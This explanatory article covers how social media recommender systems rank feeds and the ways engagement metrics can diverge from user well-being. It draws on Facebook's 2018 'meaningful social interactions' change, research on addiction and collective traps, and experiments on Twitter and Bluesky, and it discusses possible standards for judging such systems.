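# What good behaviour means for recommender systems, and how to set measurable standards for it

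## How a feed is ranked, and why its intended behaviour is hard to state

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Social networks, video and music services, news sites and online shops use them. On a social platform, the result is a feed, the ordered list of posts or videos that appears when someone opens the app. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system doesn't need a query, so the platform has almost complete control over what users see.

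The earliest recommender systems asked people what they liked. In the mid-1990s GroupLens invited readers of Usenet, then the main discussion forum on the internet, to rate posts with a single keystroke, and it used the ratings of similar readers to predict how each reader would rate other posts. Few people bothered to rate everything. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts how designers turned to things that users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. Recorded behaviour of this kind, which now includes likes, replies, shares and watch time, is called engagement, and most large platforms rank mainly by predictions of it. Researchers, legislators and the companies have proposed many corrections and replacements, but they have not agreed on what a recommender system ought to do or how to check whether it does it.

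### From a pool of posts to a list

Most large systems share a basic design, which *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues) describe in similar terms. It starts with a pool of items, possibly billions, from which moderators and automatic filters have removed whatever breaks the platform's rules. Scoring every item for every user would take far too long, so when a user opens the app, a fast and rough program cuts the pool down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates.

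A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate: like it, comment on it, share it, or watch it to the end. In Narayanan's summary, these estimates are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity is measured mostly from past behaviour, of which platforms have extensive records. By Narayanan's rough calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. The predictions are still poor for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok. The models do well in the aggregate, at identifying what will appeal to large numbers of people or to a particular niche.

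The system next combines the estimates into one number per post:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight, the number of points the company assigns to it. Weights can be negative. On X, formerly Twitter, blocking, muting or reporting an author counts against a post, according to documentation on Mintlify for the platform's published code. A ranking system's objective is the quantity engineers build it to maximise, and in this design the weights do much to define it.

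The system then adjusts the whole list. It spreads out sources and topics so that a user who likes one cook's videos doesn't get ten of them in a row. It may also push down posts that a classifier has marked as probable hate speech, or show something unfamiliar to learn whether the user likes it. Position matters a good deal because most people never reach the bottom of the feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

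An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Post A is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and Post B is a news item about a neighbourhood quarrel.

| Invented figures | Like | Comment | Reshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability for post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Post A scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.33, and post B scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.31, so the puppy comes first. If the weight of a comment rises from 5 to 15 and nothing else changes, post A scores 0.53 and post B scores 0.71, so the quarrel comes first. The order flips once a comment is worth more than 6 points. The user, the posts and the accuracy of the model's predictions are all unchanged. Somebody decided that a comment is worth fifteen likes, and nobody can tell from data on what people click whether that decision was right. The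 Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that platforms often revise such decisions.

### From a value to a working system

A company that wants its app to make people better off can fail at any of four steps: defining "better off", finding a metric for it, building that metric into the objective, and releasing the result to people who will react to it.

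Researchers who study well-being have reached little consensus on how to define it. It might mean life satisfaction, good health, close relationships or a sense of purpose, and an entertaining evening counts for more under some of these definitions than others. Any workable definition leaves out part of the original idea. It also has to specify whose welfare counts, since a feed that pleases every reader may still harm people who never open the app.

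A metric can come from users' behaviour, from surveys or from paid raters. Behavioural data is plentiful, but it is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable, but Partnership on AI observes that clickbait attracts clicks without being valuable. If older people read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate how satisfied they are. Surveys can ask about almost anything, but people don't come to a platform to answer them, and those who do answer differ from those who don't.

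Problems can also arise when engineers turn a metric into an objective. Survey answers are too few to rank billions of posts, so companies train a model to predict what each user would have answered and add the prediction to the score, alongside predicted clicks and likes. The prediction is a proxy for a survey answer that is itself a proxy. Some metrics also stop being good measures once they become targets. Time scales are another problem, because the system learns from each swipe while a person's welfare changes over months. Narayanan mentions a long Facebook experiment in which more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so stopping such a test early would lead a company to the opposite conclusion.

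Once the system is running, people adapt to it. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and uploaders filled the site with lurid thumbnails. In response, YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

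### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's overhaul of its News Feed in January 2018 was an attempt to work through this whole chain. It is unusually well documented because a former employee, Frances Haugen, later disclosed many internal documents. The public aim was close to the value in the example above. GBH's *Facebook Rolls Out New Plan for News Feed* (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that connecting with people we care about on social media can be good for well-being. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* summarises that research, which linked passive scrolling to envy and active exchange with friends to a feeling of connection. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri, then the head of News Feed, promised more posts from friends and family, more posts that start a back-and-forth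 discussion, and fewer from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The company also had a less publicised motive. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found in the internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that users would eventually leave altogether.

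Facebook's researchers had little more than a month to make "meaningful" countable. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN Business report on the same documents, describes how they went about it. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. They also drew on experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts people would write as a result. They settled on a scale that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, 15 for a reply to an event invitation and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning roughly one with at least five different words. A multiplier then reflected how close the two people were: 0.5 for members of the same group, 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures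 for event replies.)

The experiments measured what makes people post more rather than what makes them better off, so the number was biased towards activity from the start. The weights did not follow the survey closely either. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned as much as a substantial comment. Narayanan also finds the multiplier odd, because if users really engaged more with friends, the predictive model would have learned that without it. Facebook's engineers seem to have added the preference for friends by hand, giving up some immediate engagement for long-term satisfaction that the model could not measure.

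The change worked by the company's business measures. It slowed the fall in comments, and more people used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the measures that rose. These may be different quantities. Staff surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined, though people did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones.

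Facebook's internal researchers soon connected the weights with a nastier public conversation. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. According to a November 2018 memo, links to BuzzFeed articles drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

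This evidence is uneven. A political party has an incentive to blame an algorithm for its own attacks, and BuzzFeed's chief executive, who complained to Facebook that autumn, had traffic to lose. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is true, but the change could still have made them worse. The evidence that the metric was flawed is stronger than the evidence that it affected politics. Within a year of the launch, Facebook's own staff were writing that the metric's incentives for publishers did not fit the company's mission.

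Facebook fixed its ranking piecemeal. One component of the score raised a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this component limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI metric for the sake of users' well-being, but it had become a reason to hold back a measure against false and divisive posts.

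In the same year, according to Narayanan, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 and left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this gave a new advantage to posts that provoke people into commenting, though no public document confirms it. Staff also planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. They had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public. Another team trained a model on users' judgements of which posts were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

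### Why researchers call this an alignment problem

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act according to the values of the people it acts for, when nobody can write those values down in full. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues argue that recommender systems already face this problem at scale. Facebook's engineers could not write a formula for "better off", so they gave the system something countable to increase, and it did so in ways they had not intended. An exercise in *Toy alignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is to choose metrics for a social network founded in 2006 so that you would like the result in 2022. The author guesses that maximising interactions between members would produce spam, and that maximising two-way interactions would produce culture wars.

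Unlike the textbook case, a feed has no single person whose goals it should follow. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues want recommendations to match the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, and these goals conflict. They looked at how companies had changed their systems and found a recurring routine. Designers notice a problem and name it, such as "clickbait", then collect labelled examples, train a classifier, and change the ranking so that users see less of whatever the classifier detects. For clickbait, this has worked better than hand-written rules.

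Their objection is that the routine is always late. Each new concept takes months or years of work, and designers fix the problems that they and their social circles can see. The paper proposes four ways out:

- common measures of human outcomes
- a role for users and other affected people in the design
- interfaces through which a system learns a person's values interactively
- more weight for considered judgements, such as a user's verdict after looking over a month of recommendations

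One example of shared design is a service that matched donated food with volunteer drivers and recipients. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the service used the models' predictions as votes on how to make the matches. The designers reported a fairer distribution, and the participants also saw it as fairer. It is unclear how well this approach would work on a platform with billions of users who share no common task.

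A larger group, drawn from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, considered what belongs in the objective. They released their synthesis in 2022 and published a revised version in 2024. In the first version, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain that they write about values, although most of the public debate is about harms, because knowing what to avoid does not settle what to recommend. A rule against false information does not determine which true stories a news recommender should select, and "do not optimise for engagement" does not specify what to optimise for.

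Their list in the revised version has 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values such as labour and environmental sustainability. They compiled it from earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people, almost all based in the United States, and they do not present it as universal. Many of the values conflict. If a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research suggests that dieting videos harm such people, then showing that user the dieting videos they ask for would respect their control but could harm their health.

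Stray, Halevy and colleagues also describe how a company might put a value into practice, using political diversity in a news feed as the example. A team first studies the risks, including that people could reject opposing views and become more committed to their own. It then chooses a metric, perhaps the output of a model trained on raters' judgements of whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. After comparing possible designs, the team builds one, tests it on a small share of users, and negotiates with colleagues if other metrics drop. It sets numerical guardrails to stop later changes from undoing the gain, and keeps checking whether readers have become more tolerant. The procedure depends on somebody having already decided to favour diversity, and Stray, Halevy and colleagues say they have no method for making that decision.

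It is first on their list of eight open problems. Four others concern evidence: better measures of values, feedback that goes beyond behaviour, optimisation for outcomes months or years away, and ways to establish what a recommender system has caused. Another is designing controls that people want to use, since most existing ones never attract more than a few percent of users. The remaining two are research partnerships between companies and academics, and policy-making that draws on both legal and technical knowledge.

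### Four kinds of standard

Standards for a platform can apply at different points in the chain. A design standard is a rule about features. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which covers inferences about a user's preferences and interests.

An exposure standard concerns what a feed shows, how often and to whom. A German law, for instance, places content-diversity obligations on platforms. Such rules need a threshold, which is hard to find. Partnership on AI describes a review of local news recommendations in which four outlets supplied 85 of 100 top-five articles for Des Moines, Iowa. The reviewers called for more diversity but did not say how many outlets would be enough.

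Outcome standards cover effects on people, such as changes in their sleep, mood or hostility towards opponents. IEEE 7010, a well-being standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes a method that could support an outcome standard. A company measures users' well-being before and after a product change and compares the difference with the change among non-users. A regulator would still have to decide how large a fall in well-being is too large. Non-users may also differ from users in ways unrelated to the product.

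A process standard specifies what a company must assess, test, document or disclose. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess each year whether they contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, and must act on what they find. But a company can satisfy rules about process and design without making its users any better off. An outcome standard directly addresses what people care about, but is much harder to check.

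Which of these standards to choose depends on what one thinks a good recommender system does, and there are five main views. The first is that it gives people what they choose, and that their behaviour is the best evidence of their choices. The second is that it serves what people endorse on reflection, even when they click on something else. The third adds obligations to society, including to people who never use the platform. The fourth, a legal approach, would forbid only particular harms. The fifth would let each user choose the ranking, so that no company or regulator has to choose one for everybody.

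## The view that a good recommender gives people what they choose

On this view, a feed is good if people keep using it when they are free to stop. Economists infer what people want from what they do, and call the result a revealed preference. By this reasoning, someone who watches cooking videos to the end and comes back for more gives better evidence of wanting them than someone who ticks "cooking" in a survey.

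### The case for trusting behaviour

Data on what people choose is plentiful and arrives quickly. It is also time-consuming for an ordinary person to fake, because they would have to spend an hour or more watching a documentary, not just say they like documentaries.

Some form of ranking is also a service to users. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, argue that an unfiltered list is generally not a useful benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of what a platform provides. Netflix's recommendations, which draw on behavioural data, influence about 80% of what people stream on the service, according to an estimate cited by Pires (2025) in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*. That figure doesn't show whether viewers benefit, but a working paper by the marketing scholar Guy Aridor and colleagues at Netflix suggests that some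 of the influence comes from good matches. According to Forbes India's *What lures Netflix viewers?*, they found that recommendations most help moderately popular titles with a strong niche. A list ranked by overall popularity would place those titles low.

Defenders also object that every alternative lets someone else decide what is good for the user. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in February 2026 in a Los Angeles court, where a young woman was suing Meta and Google for designing Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. According to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), experts hired by Meta had said that face-altering filters contributed to body-image problems among girls, but Zuckerberg thought that removing them would be "paternalistic". Meta let people use the filters but chose not to recommend them, so even Meta did not base its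 recommendations on demand alone.

Defenders of this view answer the obvious objection, clickbait, by arguing that people will eventually leave a feed they come to regret. If people were having a bad experience, Zuckerberg asked the court, "why would they keep using the product?" He added that people who don't feel safe eventually join another community. Facebook's notification experiment, in which an early gain turned into a loss, fits this argument. So does the model of online marketplaces in *Competition Through Recommendations* (Ng, 2025), in which shoppers benefit when recommendations track value for money more precisely, and competing platforms choose more precision than a monopolist would. Shoppers can compare prices, though, so the result applies only loosely to a social feed.

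Zuckerberg was speaking as a defendant, and some of the evidence in court counted against his claims. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026), in *Takeaways*, report that he said Instagram had moved from goals for time spent to a focus on "utility and value". In a 2022 document, the company projected that average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called such figures expectations rather than goals. In March the jury found Meta and Google negligent. The verdict does not refute the argument itself, because a company that tries to increase time spent may be failing to apply the standard that its chief executive defends.

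### Retention as a measurable standard

A company could apply the standard with a holdout group: users, chosen at random, who stay on an older or simpler ranking for a year or so while everyone else gets the new one. The measure would be

retention effect = share of new-ranking users still active − share of holdout users still active

If 81% of users on the new ranking and 80% of the holdout group are still active after twelve months, the effect is +1 percentage point and the new ranking passes. Before the test begins, someone has to set its length, define "active", and decide how large a drop would be a failure.

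Such a test would catch some faults that don't appear in click data. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, describes an economic model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto. In the model, a streaming service pursues immediate engagement while repeated exposure changes people's tastes. The service gets very good at predicting what viewers will choose next, but they become less satisfied. A retention test will detect this if bored viewers cancel their subscriptions.

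The test would still leave out people who never joined, and it would count a user who returns from habit the same as one who is glad to be there. A ranking could pass just by doing better than a bad one. The two groups also share a platform, so a ranking can affect both. For example, publishers and political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's 2018 ranking. Users in a holdout group could have seen those posts too, so comparing the groups would have missed part of the ranking's effect.

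The threat of leaving is also weaker than Zuckerberg's question implies. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compares one person giving up TikTok with a ban that removes everyone at once. People valued the alternative apps substantially more under a ban. Someone who leaves alone goes to apps where fewer of their friends are active, so a feed can get much worse before many people quit.

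### Using an app more than one wants to

People may also stay on an app for longer than they would like. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment to measure this. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and counted all six as social media, although people use browsers for many other things.

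For three weeks, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

Another random group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the following day. Nobody was required or paid to use it, but 89% did. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and on average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This is a problem for the revealed-preference view, because the same person's choices reveal both a preference for scrolling and a preference for a tool that limits it.

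Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the outset that they did not want to change their phone use. For many people, then, behaviour may be a fair guide to what they want.

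The 31% depends on the model as well as on the experiment, which took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before short videos spread across the platforms. The participants were volunteers, but the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the US population. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

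A defender can accept all this and still hold that social media benefits its users. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at roughly $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Paying people to use the apps less also raised an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the researchers found no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

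Defenders can also point out that people spend more time on things that get better. Allcott and colleagues accept this, but they distinguish engaging features, which people would choose in advance to have, from addictive ones, which people use in the moment but would choose in advance to do without. This supports the platforms' claim that more use can reflect a better product, but it makes time spent a poor measure of quality, because both kinds of feature can increase it. The retention test has the same weakness, since an addictive feature may bring people back for years.

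Another reply is that users who want limits can set them. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that fewer teenagers than Mosseri had hoped used a 2021 feature meant to help them regulate their time. The rest may have been content, but Allcott and colleagues note that platforms tend to bury such tools in settings menus and that most built-in limits let the user override them at once. Mosseri does not believe that people can be clinically addicted to social media, but WCBI's *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals* reports that he speaks of "problematic use", meaning more time on Instagram than people feel good about.

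For teenagers, Meta has now given up part of the argument from choice. According to Mint's *Meta to tighten teen safety rules, age checks after $17 billion settlement*, Meta's settlement with US states includes a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which a teenager can exceed only with a parent's permission.

### Staying because everyone else does

Even people with perfect self-control can end up using something they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show how. Let u(1, X) be what using an app is worth to a person when a fraction X of other people use it, and let u(0, X) be what staying off it is worth. A world in which nobody uses the app counts as zero. For a free app, there are two ways to measure its value:

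value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existing at all = u(1, X)

A person's decision to use an app shows only that they prefer using it to being off it while others use it. Suppose that, compared with a world without the app, using it is worth −$10 to a student and being the only one off it is worth −$60. The student gains $50 by joining but would be $10 better off if the app did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

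They looked for such traps in 2023, in online experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw a random price and offer it only to people whose answers implied they would accept it. They then repeated the question, but told users that all other participants at their university were also being asked to deactivate for payment. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to receive, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves. The researchers said they would do this if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

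*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) presents these results alongside a simple survey question, shown in the last row.

| Current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
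| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Among users who wanted their platform gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Among non-users, 83% would have paid to have TikTok switched off on their campus, and 56% would have paid to have Instagram switched off.

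The percentages are less certain than the principle. All the participants were students, and only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Those who agreed may have been unusually discontented. The last two rows of the table are also inconsistent with each other, in opposite directions for the two apps.

Not every popular product fails the test. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, navigation apps had a large positive value, and only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them. But 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would have preferred a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted a new model every other year instead of every year. A defender might argue that the test catches too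 much, and that if so many successful products fail it, wishing a product away may be weak evidence about whether it is good. Luxury goods may really be traps, though, since part of their appeal is that other people don't have them.

A better defence is that neither experiment changed the ranking. Participants gave up an app, or some of their time on it, but did not switch to a different feed. A chronological feed could trap people just as well if all their friends were on it. The experiments therefore do not show that another ranking would serve users better, but they do show that people may keep using a platform they would pay to see disappear. A more attractive feed could even strengthen the trap, by making people worse off if they alone stayed away. The trap also weakens the argument that users gain billions of dollars from each platform, because Bursztyn and colleagues point out that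 earlier estimates of this kind either take other people's use as given or assume that it does not harm non-users.

### What platforms rank for besides user choice

Suppose that the view is right, and that a good recommender gives people what they choose. The feeds that companies actually run might still fall short, because companies have many other reasons to rank one item above another. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, take as their benchmark the recommendations of an independent adviser, and list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform away from it:

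- **Immediate gain:** earning from other firms' transactions, selling the platform's own offers, extracting more value from users, selling placement, creating space for advertisements, and learning users' preferences.
- **Future value:** engagement and retention, shaping how users perceive what they see, steering demand to suit operations, making users dependent on the company's wider range of services, and protecting the platform's position as a gateway.
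- **Influence, welfare and integrity:** persuasion on behalf of third parties, ideological or social influence, public welfare, and the platform's own safety and integrity.

Pursuing engagement and retention is one of the listed ways a recommender can depart from what an independent adviser would do. A platform funded by advertising earns money from each extra minute, whether or not the user is glad to have spent it, while an independent adviser would have no reason to prolong the visit.

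Even "the best match" can depend on which objective the platform chooses. In their companion paper, Franck and Peitz consider a shop that scores each offer as v − αp, where v is the offer's estimated value to the user, p is its price, and α sets how much the price counts. In an invented example, hotel A is worth $100 to a traveller and costs $80, while hotel B is worth $90 and costs $60. Hotel A ranks first if α is 0, by 100 to 90, but hotel B ranks first if α is 1, by 30 to 20, because it leaves the traveller with more after paying. A platform that takes a percentage of the price earns more from hotel A, and it can truthfully call hotel A the better match because hotel A is worth more to the traveller before the price is subtracted.

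Franck and Peitz warn that a difference in ranking is not enough to show why the rankings differ. A retention test would not show the reason either if the holdout group's feed was designed for the same commercial aims. To find out how much those aims harm users, a company would have to give some people a feed designed without them.

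## The view that a good recommender serves what people endorse on reflection

On this view, a good feed gives people what they would choose after thinking about it, even if they click on something else in the moment. The evidence for such choices is mostly stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. If someone watches celebrity gossip until one in the morning and says the next day that it was a waste of time, the company has conflicting evidence about what that person wants. Defenders of this view think the later judgment should usually count for more than the viewing.

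The argument applies even to companies that aren't greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy but makes them worse off because it can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

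### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there.

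The model has four main quantities:

- **Value (v):** the average benefit of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
- **Span (q):** the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p):** the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- **Outside option (W):** what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time that one item takes.

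A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

time spent = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

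reflective value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the reflective value would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens to five feeds when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
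| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average visit from five items to six. One makes the user better off and the other worse off, but a company that looks only at visit length can't tell which is which. If it keeps increasing moreishness as long as visits get longer, it will stop when p is about 0.71, where a visit lasts 7.5 items and is worth nothing to the user. Slightly beyond that point, the user quits altogether, which may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

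Moreish content isn't always bad. If the items that hook people are also the ones they value most, reflective value may rise with time spent before it falls. Time spent can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos can hold someone's attention for an hour when one short video would have been more useful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising reflective value if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A platform that meets both conditions can safely keep using time spent as its measure.

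They also suggest ways for a platform to find out whether its feed appeals to impulse or to what people endorse on reflection. It could ask people how satisfied they are after short and long visits, or check whether fewer people are opening the app while those who do stay longer. It could also insert a reminder to take a break, which gives people a chance to reflect. If many people leave at that moment, impulse was probably keeping them there.

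The model is not fitted to data, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives that assumption some support for people who chose to limit their own scrolling. Many participants did not want to change their phone use, and for them the two selves' preferences may not differ much.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

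Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference on a real platform. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from the participant. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

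Participants then read the tweets from both sets in random order and answered questions about each one. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether its author was hostile to a political out-group, meaning the other side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

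The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers about the chronological tweets varied. A plus sign means the engagement-ranked tweets scored higher.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
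| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues found that the engagement-ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings partly on whether people come back. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

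The last two rows matter most for this view. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, which is a point in favour of trusting behaviour. Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so on politics at least, people said they preferred tweets from the feed that kept them there for less time.

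The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged 20 tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling through a feed. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom people followed.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's opponents, and less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. They found no significant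 difference between this feed and Twitter's in how participants felt about either side.

A defender can reply that about 20 tweets is a very small pool, and that Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool contained any. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. That version works better, but it relies on an added value the researchers chose.

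They also contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, a feed that serves people's considered wishes will be somewhat one-sided, and anyone who objects to that needs a reason beyond what users want for themselves.

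Later work has strengthened the case against ranking by engagement more than the case for ranking by stated preference. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in May 2026, on Bluesky, a social network with an open design that lets outsiders build feeds. Over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, engagement-based feeds increased users' exposure to moral outrage and political content and made them worse at judging social norms. A chronological feed and one that diversified content both exposed people to less contentious material and gave them a positive experience. The experiment used working feeds during a live campaign, which addresses one worry about the Twitter audit, but none of the three types of feed ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

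Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked Americans aged 18 to 24 to reflect on this gap. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers then had them design a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds were higher in quality than one built to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

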